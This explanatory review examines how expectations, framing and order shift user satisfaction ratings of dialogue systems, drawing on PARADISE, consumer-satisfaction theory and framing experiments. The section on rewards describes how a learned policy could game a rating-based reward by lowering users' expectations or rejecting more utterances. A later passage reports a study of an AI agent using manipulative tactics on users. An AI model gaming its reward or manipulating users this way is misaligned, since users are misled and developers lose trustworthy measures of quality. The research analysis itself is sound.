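# How expectations, framing and order change users' satisfaction ratings of dialogue systems

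## What does a satisfaction rating of a dialogue system record?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people, by voice or in writing. Examples include telephone lines that read out train times, customer-service chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers judge these systems partly by asking users how satisfied they are. A satisfaction rating is the score a user gives to a dialogue or a system. It can be a thumbs up or down, a single number, or the sum of a user's answers to several questions. Researchers have collected these scores for decades to compare systems. Some have also used the scores, or a formula that predicts them, to train systems in what to say.

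In an invented example, two employees phone the same system to hear their email. A colleague has told one of them that it understands almost anything a caller says, while the other has heard that it is a rough prototype. In both calls, the system mishears the caller twice and then reads out the right message. The first employee gives it 2 out of 5, and the second gives it 4. The software does not explain the difference, because it performed the same way in both calls. Each employee judged the call against the quality they expected. The first employee could also have given the higher rating, since praise sometimes pulls a rating up towards the expectation (assimilation) instead of pushing it away (contrast).

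Whether the 2 and the 4 count as errors depends on what the rating is for. Speech Technology's *Ten Criteria for Measuring Effective Voice User Interfaces* defines caller satisfaction as how well a voice interface meets the caller's expectations, and adds that people may expect mediocre service from Yugo, a cheap make of car, but not from Mercedes-Benz. By that definition, both employees answered correctly. But developers usually want ratings to indicate usability, which is how Walker, Litman and colleagues used them in *PARADISE*, the paper that introduced the best-known framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems. A system's usability should not depend on what colleagues say about it, so for this purpose expectations distort the rating. Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, list "freedom from contamination" among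 the properties that any measure needs, meaning that extraneous variables should not influence it.

Researchers have never quite settled which of these they are measuring. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues reviewed 122 studies in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* and found that researchers measure the same concept in many different ways, so it is often unclear what they have measured. Their own example of how to measure satisfaction is to ask whether the system met the user's expectations.

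### How evaluators collect ratings

The researchers at AT&T who developed PARADISE (short for PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation) tried it on ELVIS, a system that read callers their email over the telephone. After each of three calls, the caller filled in a form on a web page. Walker (2011), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, prints the nine satisfaction questions, among them:

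- "In this conversation, did ELVIS understand what you said?"
- "Was the pace of interaction with ELVIS appropriate in this conversation?"
- "Did ELVIS work the way you expected him to in this conversation?"

The other six questions concern the clarity of the voice, the ease of finding a message, whether the caller knew what to say, slow replies, a comparison with touch-tone voicemail, and whether the caller would use ELVIS regularly. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues explain that most answers ranged from "almost never" to "almost always", and some were yes, no or maybe. The researchers converted each answer to a number from 1 to 5 and added these up. (Walker gives the possible range as 8 to 40, although nine such answers would total between 9 and 45.) Some later studies instead asked users how far they agreed with a set of statements.

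The third question in the list makes the caller's expectation directly part of the total score. One caller's answer to it can change that caller's total by up to four points. For comparison, callers gave an average of 28.9 to the version of ELVIS that led them step by step and 25.0 to the version that left the initiative to them. A single question could not plausibly shift the average by four points, but the question about voicemail also ties the score to something outside the call, and expectations can influence the other seven answers even though those questions don't mention them.

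Hone and Graham argued that the total of a questionnaire's answers is meaningless unless all the questions measure the same thing. Their alternative, SASSI, began as 50 statements about speech systems, which users of eight systems rated on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They analysed the 214 usable questionnaires with factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers rise and fall together. This left 34 statements in six groups: accuracy of response, likeability, cognitive demand, annoyance, speed, and "habitability", meaning how well the user's idea of the system matches the system. The accuracy group included the statement that the system didn't always do what the user expected. People who thought a system was accurate also tended to say it did what they expected, so an evaluator cannot infer what a user expected from that item alone.

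The International Telecommunication Union has a framework for questionnaires about telephone services, Recommendation P.851. Many evaluators instead ask for a single score, either at the end of the dialogue or after every exchange between user and system. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) uses scores given after every exchange. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls to a bus information line and rated each of the 2,897 exchanges from 1 to 5. Every dialogue started at 5, on the reasoning that nothing unsatisfying had happened yet. The starting score therefore did not reflect how callers expected the call to go.

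Such ratings are hard to get outside a laboratory, because asking callers to press a key or speak a score disturbs the dialogue and makes it longer. Ultes and colleagues therefore compared callers' scores with those of trained students who listened to the recordings and tried to take the caller's point of view. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, and Ultes and colleagues recommend expert ratings in general. Present-day assistants collect users' ratings more easily, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the reply. These ratings carry very little information, come only from users who bother to press a button, and don't record what the user was comparing the reply with.

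In the ELVIS data, four measures of what happened in the call accounted for 39% of the variance in satisfaction. The other 61% may reflect callers' expectations, but also differences between generous and severe callers, chance, and features of the call that nobody logged. The analysis does not separate these. Similarly, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues found in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* that task success and dialogue costs alone did not predict satisfaction well in conversations with librarians. Overlapping speech in the parts unrelated to the task was somewhat predictive, presumably because it reflects rapport.

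Ratings can also miss real differences in quality. Hone and Graham cite a large-sample experiment in which users' overall ratings did not differ between versions of one interface with perfect, intermediate and low accuracy. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, concluded that researchers mostly put satisfaction measures, including PARADISE's, together ad hoc and rarely validate them.

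### Four influences and how to tell them apart

An *expectation* is the level of quality a user anticipates before or during the dialogue. For example, a user may expect the system to understand whole sentences. Hone and Graham point out that users of speech systems bring strong ideas from human conversation, so nearly all of them have expectations. *Framing* is information or wording that changes how the user sees the system without changing the system, such as the word "prototype" on an instruction page. It often works by changing expectations, but a note that a charity built the system might make users sympathetic without changing the quality they expect. A *questionnaire effect* comes from the questionnaire itself, as when "Was it easy?" and "How hard was it?" get different scores for the same call. An *order effect* comes from what the user did earlier. For example, a caller who has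 just struggled with a worse system may rate the next one generously.

Order matters even with a single system. Walker and colleagues tested a version of ELVIS that left the initiative to callers, and found that its performance score rose from task to task as callers learned how to use it. The researchers included "in this conversation" in their questions, hoping callers would judge each call by itself.

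To tell which influence changed the ratings, an evaluator has to vary one and hold the others constant. In a *between-subjects* design, each participant sees one condition. The invented case of the two employees needs this design, because nobody could read both descriptions and believe that the system is both excellent and a prototype. In a *within-subject* design, each participant sees several conditions. How harshly a person rates then affects all of that person's scores alike, and the evaluator needs fewer people, but the order of the conditions can affect the ratings. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means giving different participants the systems in different orders so that each system appears equally often in each position. Some experiments use no working system. In a *Wizard of Oz* study, a hidden person produces the replies that users believe come from the machine. If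 that person keeps to a script, the quality of the replies can stay nearly constant while the evaluator changes the description.

An evaluator can show that expectations changed ratings only if she assigns callers to conditions at random. If she merely asks callers beforehand how good they think the system will be, and the optimists later give higher ratings, their optimism may be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. People who like gadgets may both expect more and give higher ratings. People with clear voices may expect more because machines have understood them before, and then have better calls. If she instead chooses at random which description of the system each caller reads, gadget lovers and clear speakers end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and a difference in average rating too large for chance must come from the description. To attribute that difference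 to expectations, she also has to check that the description changed what callers anticipated and that the calls went equally well in both groups, because someone who expects little of a machine may speak to it more slowly and clearly, and so have a better call.

In the first 219 dialogues of Walker's ELVIS study, the system chose at random whether to lead the caller or let the caller lead, so the difference between 28.9 and 25.0 is good evidence about the two strategies. She then tested an improved version on six new callers, whose average was 31.7 against 27.5 for all the earlier dialogues, a statistically significant rise (p = .047). This second comparison is weaker because the six callers were a separate, later group, and anything peculiar to them, including their expectations, may have contributed to the rise.

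### When the rating becomes the reward

That improved version came from learning. A *policy* is the rule by which a dialogue system chooses what to say next. For ELVIS it amounted to a table that fixed, for each of 18 situations, which of the available moves to make: whether to lead the caller, for example, or how to summarise an inbox. Walker counted 1,062,882 possible policies. A *reward* is the number that learning tries to increase. She did not feed in the callers' ratings as they stood but a formula that predicted them:

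Performance = 0.27 × Comp + 0.54 × MRS − 0.09 × BargeIn% + 0.15 × Rejection%

Comp is the caller's yes-or-no answer to whether they completed the task, and MRS is a score for how well the system understood the caller. BargeIn% and Rejection% measure how often the caller interrupted and how often the system failed to understand with confidence, relative to the length of the dialogue. All four are on a common scale, so their weights can be compared.

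The reward arrives only when the call is over, and the algorithm has to carry it back to the earlier choices. It does so by giving each move *a* in situation *s* a value *U*, which is the average value of the situations *s′* that may follow, provided the system makes its best move from there on:

U(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max U(a′, s′)

P is the probability that the move leads to that situation, as estimated from the logged calls. The values settle after repeated passes through the data, and the policy is to take the move with the highest value in each situation. ELVIS learned this way to lead the caller and, when several messages matched a request, to start reading the first one at once.

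A satisfaction score may be good enough for comparing two systems but still be a poor thing to maximise. A rating can be written as r = q + b, where q is the quality the user received and b is everything else that moved the score (real influences may not add up so neatly). If the callers of two systems come from the same pool, read the same instructions and fill in the same form, b is on average the same for both and cancels out when the systems are compared. But a policy can change b, because what the system says affects how much the user expects. For example, an opening remark that the system often mishears people could lower the user's standard for the rest of the call. Learning that maximises r rewards a point gained this way as much as a point gained through better service.

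The ELVIS formula gives Rejection% a positive weight, so if the other terms stay equal, a call in which the system more often failed to understand the user scores higher. This is probably because the recognition score already takes rejections into account. The positive weight does little harm when an evaluator ranks finished calls, but a system that could choose when to reject an utterance could, considering that term alone, increase its reward by rejecting more of them. ELVIS could not do this because its rejection prompts were fixed.

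Walker's more basic reservation about using satisfaction as the only reward was that it does not reflect whether the system helped the user complete the task. Her formula does include completion, but she included it because a regression on the callers' ratings had identified it as a predictor of satisfaction. She also used the callers' own reports of completion instead of the objective check that the web form allowed, because earlier results had shown that perceived success predicted satisfaction better.

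## Why can the same expectation raise one rating and lower another?

In the example of the two employees, the one who had heard praise for the email system rated it lower, but praise can also raise a rating. Most research on when each happens concerns consumer products, from ballpoint pens to online banking. In all the theories, people judge a product partly against what they expected, but the theories differ on whether this moves the judgement towards the expectation or away from it.

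### What the theories predict for a user who expects too much

Suppose a caller expects a service worth 4 out of 5 and receives one worth 3.5. According to assimilation theory, people are uncomfortable when experience contradicts a belief, so the caller reduces the discomfort by seeing the service as closer to what she expected, and might rate it 3.7. According to contrast theory, she exaggerates the difference. The service then seems worse to her than it would to someone who expected 3.5, and she might rate it 3.3.

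Rolph Anderson (1973), in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, compared these theories with two others. Generalised negativity predicts that any mismatch lowers the rating, even when the product is better than the buyer expected. Assimilation-contrast theory predicts that ratings move towards expectations when the gap between expectation and product is small, and away from them when it is large. Anderson had people judge a ballpoint pen after reading descriptions that varied in how much they promised. People judged the pen less favourably when the description promised far too much than when it exaggerated somewhat less. Assimilation-contrast theory can explain that drop, but assimilation alone cannot, because it predicts that ratings keep rising with the promises.

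Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, explained satisfaction by expectation and disconfirmation, which is the difference between what people experienced and what they expected. In Anderson and Sullivan's (1993) account of the theory, the expectation serves as a baseline or anchor, and disconfirmation moves satisfaction up or down from there. A caller who expects too much therefore starts from a high baseline and then loses points for her disappointment. The theory does not specify which effect is larger, so her rating could end up above or below 3.5. Oliver found support for the model in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu vaccination. But he measured expectations instead of assigning them at random, so other explanations remain possible.

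*Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (Bhattacherjee, 2001) adapted the theory to explain why people keep using software after adopting it, with evidence from a survey of online banking users. In this model, satisfaction depends on confirmation (how well the system matched the user's expectations) and on how useful the user now finds the system, which itself depends partly on confirmation. According to Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, Bhattacherjee left out perceived performance on the assumption that confirmation already accounts for its influence. The model predicts only lower satisfaction for the caller who expects too much, because low confirmation reduces her satisfaction both directly and by making the system seem less useful.

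Experiments suggest that satisfaction depends on quality itself as well as on disconfirmation, the gap between what people expected and what they experienced. If only the gap mattered, Johar points out in *Attaining Satisfaction*, two consumers who both got what they expected would be equally satisfied. A caller who expected a 2 and got a 2 would be as satisfied as one who expected a 5 and got a 5, which seems wrong. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (Tse and Wilton, 1988) describes a laboratory experiment in which perceived product performance influenced satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. Anderson and Sullivan cite similar findings for durable goods. In their own model, satisfaction depends on perceived quality and disconfirmation, and expectations have no separate direct effect.

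### A simple linear model

Anderson and Sullivan's two ingredients combine easily with assimilation. The equations below are an illustration, not a law that researchers have fitted to ratings. (The letters *a*, *b* and *s* do not mean what they meant in the equations of the previous section.)

Let *q* be the quality that the system delivers and *e* the user's expectation, both on the same scale as the rating. Assimilation pulls the perceived quality *p* towards the expectation:

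p = (1 − a)q + a·e

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user perceives the quality exactly as it is, and at 1 she perceives only what she expected. Her rating *s* is the perceived quality plus a bonus or penalty for disconfirmation:

s = p + b(p − e)

The weight *b* is zero or more. If the perceived quality falls short of the expectation, the bracket is negative and the rating drops below *p*. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

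s = (1 + b)(1 − a)q + [a(1 + b) − b]e

The expectation now has two opposite effects. Each extra point of expectation raises the rating by *a*(1 + *b*) because it improves what the user perceives, and lowers it by *b* because the user also compares that perception with the expectation. A higher expectation therefore raises the rating only if *a* is greater than *b*/(1 + *b*).

The table shows the ratings for a service of quality 3.5.

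| Weights | User expects 3 | User expects 4 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.5 | 3.675 | 3.325 |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.2 | 3.36 | 3.64 |

With the weights 0.1 and 0.5, a user who expects 4 perceives a quality of 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.55. That is 0.45 below her expectation, so she subtracts half of 0.45 and gives 3.325. High expectations lower her rating because *a* is below one third, the threshold above which they would raise it. With the weights 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is one sixth, so high expectations raise the rating. Both users receive the same service, but a developer who cared only about the score would want to undersell the system to the first and oversell it to the second.

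The model can also be written as s = q + c(e − q), where c = a(1 + b) − b. So a user with an accurate expectation gives an accurate rating, whatever the weights. For other users, the rating error is *c* times the gap between expectation and quality, e − q. In the table, *c* is −0.35 for the first pair of weights and 0.28 for the second.

### What the straight line leaves out

In the model, a disappointment changes the rating as much as a pleasant surprise of the same size. But according to prospect theory, which Encyclopedia.pub applies to consumer satisfaction, people give more weight to results below their reference point than to results above it. Suppose that *a* is 0.25, and that *b* is 0.5 for disappointments but only 0.2 for pleasant surprises. For the same service of quality 3.5, a user who expects 3 then gives 3.45, one who expects 3.5 gives 3.5, and one who expects 4 gives about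 3.44. In this case, overselling and underselling both lower the rating compared with an accurate description.

There is some evidence that the relationship between expectations and satisfaction is not the same for everyone. *An Extended Perspective on the Antecedents of Satisfaction* draws on a large field study in which expectations, disconfirmation and satisfaction were related differently for satisfied and dissatisfied consumers, and differently again for satisfied consumers who said the product had exceeded their expectations.

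The weights may also change with the size of the gap, as assimilation-contrast theory predicts. If they are 0.4 and 0.2 when the gap is small, a user who expects 4 gives a rating of 3.64. If they are 0.1 and 0.5 when the gap is large, a user who expects 5 gives a rating of 2.975. Modest exaggeration would then raise ratings and gross exaggeration would lower them, which is roughly what Anderson found with pens.

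The model also has only one standard of comparison, but a user may compare a system with what she predicted, what she wanted, or what similar products usually offer. Tse and Wilton explored whether people make several such comparisons at once. Finally, in the model, expectations don't affect the quality itself. That is a reasonable assumption for a pen, but it is doubtful for a dialogue because expectations can change how callers speak.

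### When an expectation becomes a standard

The equations do not explain why assimilation would be strong in one case and the comparison strong in another. Bless and Schwarz (2010) offer an explanation from social psychology. To judge something, people form one mental picture of it and another of what they are comparing it with. Information that goes into the first picture produces assimilation, and information that goes into the second produces contrast. For example, suppose a colleague tells a caller that the email system understands whole sentences. If the caller takes this as a fact about the system, they may interpret an ambiguous reply charitably. If the colleague instead says that the system is like having a secretary, the caller may picture a real secretary and find the system poor by comparison.

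Bless and Schwarz name three things that affect how people use a piece of information: whether they think something irrelevant brought it to mind, whether it seems representative of what they are judging, and whether conversational norms make it appropriate to use. A caller who suspects that the praise was a sales pitch may therefore try to discount it. In a review of research on how people form impressions of others, DeCoster (2004) reports that people who notice such an influence commonly overcorrect, biasing their judgement in the opposite direction. Extreme examples can also produce contrast without any correction, because people use them as standards of comparison.

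The effect of an expectation also depends on its source. Zellner, Strickhouser and Tornow note in *Disconfirmed hedonic expectations produce perceptual contrast, not assimilation* that when people rate how much they like something, labels and advertising usually lead to assimilation, while experience of other items usually leads to contrast. This suggests that praising a dialogue system would raise its rating, while having people use a better system first would lower it. The pattern is only a tendency, though, because their own experiments produced both assimilation and contrast.

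A software experiment is consistent with the point about experience. In *Investigating perception biases on intellectual property search systems*, researchers randomly assigned people to try an easy search system, a difficult one, or neither before using the target system. Those who started with the difficult system viewed the target system significantly more positively than those who started with the easy one.

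How closely people examine an experience may also affect whether an expectation raises or lowers their rating. *What You Expect is What You Get* cites laboratory research in which fine-grained evaluations led to contrast. If this carries over to dialogue systems, a caller who scores every exchange may be more likely than one who presses a thumbs-up button at the end to notice that the system falls short of expectations.

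Some contrast may come from how users interpret the words on a rating scale rather than from what they perceive. Dimofte and Johansson (2009), in *Scale-dependent automatic shifts in brand evaluation standards*, found that people can rate one brand as objectively inferior to another and still see it as subjectively equal or better. Low expectations improved ratings on verbal scales but not on numerical ones. Similarly, a caller could report that a rough prototype understood six of her ten requests and call that "good", then use a famous assistant that understood eight and call that "poor". She would know that the assistant understood more, but would be using "good" to mean "good for a prototype".

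### Experiments with interactive products

Raita and Oulasvirta (2011), in *Too good to be bad*, tested how reviews affected 36 people's ratings of an unfamiliar mobile device. Some participants first read a positive review, some a negative one and the rest none. Half of the participants then did easy tasks and half did hard ones. In the final questionnaire, those who had read the positive review rated the device significantly better than both other groups, even after the hard tasks, most of which participants failed. *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable, study finds* (2010), a news report on an earlier presentation of the research, describes the effect as users forgiving usability problems in a device they had expected to be good.

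This is assimilation, even though the gap between promise and experience was large and assimilation-contrast theory would predict contrast. Participants may have blamed themselves or the tasks for their failures, or felt that they ought to agree with the review. With three kinds of preparation and two levels of difficulty, there were only about six people per combination, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

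Michalco, Simonsen and Hornbæk (2015) found both effects in two crowdsourced experiments. Participants read either a neutral review of a simple online game or one meant to influence their expectations, then played the game and rated it. When the game confirmed their expectations, their ratings tended to move toward those expectations (assimilation). When its quality differed from what they expected, their ratings tended to move away from their expectations (contrast) and correlated with the size of the difference.

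That correlation is weaker evidence for contrast than it may seem. Even if players ignored their expectations and rated only the quality they experienced, those who had a better time would give higher ratings and report more positive disconfirmation, because both depend on the quality of the experience. The same problem affects surveys such as Bhattacherjee's. It also makes it hard to interpret the close relation between disconfirmation and satisfaction in Schiebler's (2019) meta-analysis, in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*. The meta-analysis also found that consumers assimilate their ratings towards their expectations.

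Neither praise nor criticism is reliably the stronger influence on ratings. Livingston, Nacke and Mandryk (2011), in *The Impact of Negative Game Reviews and User Comments on Player Experience*, found that professional reviews and user comments both affected players' ratings of a game, and that negative comments had an especially clear effect. With the mobile device, the group that differed from the others was the one that read the positive review.

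Even an experiment that assigns both quality and expectation at random cannot separate assimilation from comparison using ratings alone. In the linear model, an experimenter can determine only *c* from ratings, and many pairs of weights produce the same *c*. For example, *c* is 0.28 if *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2, but also if *a* is 0.52 and *b* is 0.5. To find both weights, the experimenter needs a separate measure of perceived quality, such as callers' estimates of how many of their requests the system understood. If praise raises those estimates while the system's actual performance stays the same, the praise has changed what callers perceive. If praise changes only the rating, it has changed the standard callers apply or how willing they are to give a high score.

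## Does a description of the system change how users rate it?

Most of the experiments described so far used pens, phones, games or search systems. An evaluator of a dialogue system can keep the software the same and change only what users hear about it beforehand, but has less control over the conversation that follows. Four research groups have run such experiments since 2006. In each, the description changed at least some of the ratings, but not always in the same direction. People who expected little of a travel assistant liked it more, while people who expected a mental-health chatbot to care about them rated its advice higher.

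### One navigation system with two introductions

Jokinen (2007), in *Usability in Location-Based Services*, describes how 17 people tried MUMS, a route finder for public transport in Helsinki that ran on a handheld computer. Users could speak to it, tap a touch-screen map with a pen, or do both at once, and it answered with synthetic speech and a route on the map. One group was told that they would be using a speech interface that also accepted touch, and the other that they would be using a touch interface that could also hold a spoken dialogue. Both descriptions were true, and neither praised the system. After a 15-minute introductory course, the users filled in a form about how well they expected the system to perform. Both groups then did the same tasks, which involved finding public transport to certain places, and filled in the form again.

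The speech group found the system slower than the touch group did, although its response time did not depend on how users entered their requests. They were also disappointed with using speech alone, but they liked the map better than the touch group did. The touch group found speech slightly better than they had expected, were happier with how often the system interpreted them correctly, and thought the system was helpful and considerate, but the map fell short of their expectations.

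Each group therefore judged the feature that its introduction had put first more harshly. Jokinen argues that this is because people who think they are using a speech interface expect the fluency of human conversation, while people who think they are using a touch interface treat speech as an extra. The speech recogniser worked similarly for both groups, so recognition errors cannot explain the difference. This is a contrast effect on individual features. A single overall score might have missed it, because disappointment with speech and pleasure at the map would partly cancel out.

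The evidence is weak, though. An even split would put only eight or nine people in each group, and Jokinen does not say that the assignment was random. She reports no averages or test statistics for these comparisons, and describes some of the differences as not significant. *User expectations and real experience on a multimodal interactive system* (Jokinen and Hurtig, 2006), an earlier report on the evaluation, mentions significant differences "among various user groups", but responses also varied with age and experience. Users under 35 were more disappointed with how interesting the system was, and experienced users were more critical in general. With so few people, two or three extra experienced users in the speech group could have produced part of the pattern. The users had also tried the system during the course, so the first form did not record the effect of the introduction alone.

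### A toddler, a teenager, an executive or a professional

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested more people, using descriptions that implied how good the system was. Participants planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by text chat. They had to compare options and choose a hotel and round-trip flights. Before the chat, four groups each read a different description, which said the bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A fifth group read no such description.

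In this Wizard of Oz study, five customer-support workers typed the replies instead of a bot. They looked up hotels and flights in a database, used template answers for many common requests, and kept their tone neutral. If a question went beyond the database, they replied that they did not have the information. The researchers assigned them to conditions at random, and they did not know which description a participant had read. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how they thought the system worked and excluded 13 who suspected a human, which left 140.

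The four descriptions varied in competence and warmth, which social psychologists regard as the two main dimensions on which people judge each other. In a preliminary survey, raters saw the professional and the executive as competent, and the professional and the toddler as warm. The table shows the effect of competence, with all scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
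|---|---|---|
| Usability, expected before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate, after use | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The usability score combined four answers: whether the system was frustrating, whether it was easy to use, whether it needed too much correcting, and whether it met the user's requirements. Before the chat, people expected more from the competent-sounding bots, but afterwards they rated those bots lower than the less competent-sounding ones. The difference was larger for intention to adopt, which combined users' willingness to keep using the service with how likely they thought they were to use it in future. Competence accounted for about 12% of the variance in intention to adopt and 6% of the variance in usability.

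These results fit contrast. Each extra point of expected usability was associated with a loss of about 0.64 points after use (0.44 divided by 0.69), which would make *c* −0.64 in the previous section's linear model. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes. That may be true of particular mistakes, but the high-competence group was not disappointed on average, since its usability score also rose, from 3.10 to 3.58. The human operators did better than both groups expected, and exceeded the low-competence group's expectations by more. The experiment is therefore not good evidence about products that fall short of their descriptions.

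Some of the difference in usability ratings may come from how participants understood the questions. The brand experiments with verbal rating scales suggest that a person who has just read "toddler" may answer "easy to use" but mean "easy to use, for a toddler". This explanation works less well for intention to adopt, because someone who would not use the service again has little reason to say they would just because it did better than a toddler.

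Before the chat, people who had read a warm description of the bot expected more warmth than those who had read a cold one (3.53 against 2.71), but their ratings of its warmth afterwards did not differ significantly (3.64 against 3.50). The bot's neutral replies seem to have overridden most of what the description suggested. The warm description still made people more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85), which Khadpe and colleagues take as partial support for assimilation.

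However, people who had read a warm description also used more words per conversation (101 against 82) and typically spent about four minutes longer with the bot. Their greater willingness to cooperate may come from the description itself or from the longer conversation it encouraged. An automatic count of different types of words found no significant differences between the conditions, so there is no sign that the competence descriptions changed the conversations, though the count could have missed subtler changes.

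In a second experiment, Khadpe and colleagues compared five descriptions with 20 people each. Average intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional; the fifth description was "middle schooler". The researchers conclude that intention to adopt falls steadily as expected competence rises, but the only significant differences were between the toddler and other descriptions. People who had read no description thought afterwards that the assistant was roughly like a recent graduate. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that an absurdly low expectation improved the ratings of a good assistant. It is less clear whether a moderately low expectation would do so.

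The descriptions that set low expectations led to the best ratings after use, but they also made people less willing to try the system. In a third study, 80 new people each read one of the four original descriptions and, without using the system, rated how likely they were to try it and to use it long term. The average was 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.5 for the others. The professional scored highest, at 3.35, while the toddler scored 1.63.

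This also makes ratings harder to interpret outside the laboratory. In the experiment, people who read "toddler" used the assistant because the researchers asked them to. On the open market, only the few who chose it despite that description would rate it, and they might be unusually curious or patient. One remedy Khadpe and colleagues propose is to attract users with a competent-sounding description and lower their expectations once the conversation begins, for example by having the agent say that it is still learning.

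Khadpe and colleagues also asked people to rate the publicity for five real chatbots, including Replika and Woebot. People judged that it implied a level of competence between a recent graduate and a trained professional. If the experimental results also apply to real products, this publicity may have left users with somewhat less goodwill toward the chatbots. But the products differed in so many other ways that their success or failure cannot test this idea, and the researchers say that it cannot fully explain how the chatbots fared.

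### A caring chatbot or a manipulative one

Users can't check an assistant's motives as easily as they can check whether it can book a hotel. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes studied descriptions of motives in an experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental-health companion for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend.

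The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. According to Scientific American, they told one group that the program was an ordinary text-completion program without motives, another that its makers had trained it to have empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model that writes fluent text. The other half talked to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

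In the positive group, 88% believed the chatbot was empathetic, and 79% of the neutral group believed it was neutral, but only 44% of the negative group believed the warning. Liu suggests that the warning made people suspicious in general, so they formed their own opinions. An evaluator who compares a positive with a negative description may therefore be comparing one that most people believed with one that fewer than half did.

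People who heard the positive description rated the chatbot's mental-health advice higher, which fits assimilation. This comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment because it groups people by the description they heard. MIT News also reports that people who believed the chatbot was caring rated it higher than people who believed it was manipulative. This second comparison is weaker because people partly chose what to believe, and the suspicious ones may be harsher judges in general.

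The conversations also differed. People who believed that the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively. The opposite happened when people thought it was manipulative, and the effect grew as the conversation went on. The description could therefore raise a rating by changing how a user saw the replies or by leading the user to write in a way that produced nicer replies. In the second case, part of the higher rating would reflect a real difference in the replies. This was much less likely in the travel experiment, where the wizards used templates and a neutral tone.

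The descriptions had larger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, possibly because GPT-3 can pick up a user's tone more easily. But GPT-3's replies are also more convincing as signs of empathy, so the result does not show how much of the effect came through the conversation.

Changing the description after the conversation avoids this problem, because the replies can no longer change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) comes close to this. People talked to an AI agent that used manipulative tactics. Some saw notices about the manipulation during the conversation, while the control group first learned of it in the debriefing, when the researchers explained the study. Ratings of the agent fell after the debriefing in both groups, and fell more sharply in the control group on three of five questions.

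The notices mainly affected judgements of the agent's character. Participants trusted it less but did not necessarily think it was less competent. The debriefing was true and relevant, so it was reasonable for them to change their minds about the agent's honesty. But some may also have lowered their ratings because the researchers had just told them about the manipulation and then asked the same questions again.

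Some researchers compare such effects to a placebo, a treatment that makes patients feel better although it contains no active ingredient. Morabito and his co-authors, whose own experiment is described below, cite *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in human–computer interaction* (Kosch and others, 2023) as evidence that the way an AI system is presented affects perception and behaviour regardless of what the system can do. The closest equivalent of a placebo would be to tell people that an AI is helping them when nothing is. In the experiments in this section, however, users always received answers, which they could compare with the description.

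### Language models under another model's name

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested descriptions like those people see when choosing an assistant. Their 162 participants each used one of six language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, or Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. A web page introduced a model with its name, release year, knowledge cutoff and scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity. For one third of participants, the page described the model they would use ("matched"). For another third, it described a better model from the same company ("oversold"), and for the rest, a worse one ("undersold").

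Participants then did three tasks with the model, always in the same order. They tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. They had to spend at least five minutes on each task, and the best entry won 10 dollars.

Before and after the session, participants rated the model's usefulness and ease of use with one questionnaire and its intelligence with another. These were the average ratings before use:

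| | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 4.05 | 4.21 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 5.33 | 5.46 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both questionnaires (p = .029 for usefulness and ease of use, p = .0009 for intelligence). Morabito and colleagues did not correct these values for the number of tests they ran. With a standard correction for the six comparisons they made between groups before use, the difference in intelligence would remain significant, but the one in usefulness would not. They argue that finding each effect on two questionnaires guards against false positives, but this helps less than it seems to because the same people filled in both in the same sitting.

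Underselling changed ratings of perceived intelligence more than overselling did. The undersold group rated the model's intelligence 0.54 points lower than the matched group, while the oversold group rated it only 0.13 points higher. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use did not show this pattern. The oversold group was 0.16 points above the matched group and the undersold group 0.09 points below it, and neither difference was significant. In the travel experiment, the low-competence description changed expectations more than the high-competence one. People who had read no description expected a usability of 2.99, compared with 3.10 in the high-competence group and 2.41 in the low-competence group. Perhaps people already expect so much of these systems that a description can more easily lower their expectations than raise them, but the ratings of the language models' usefulness do not support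 this.

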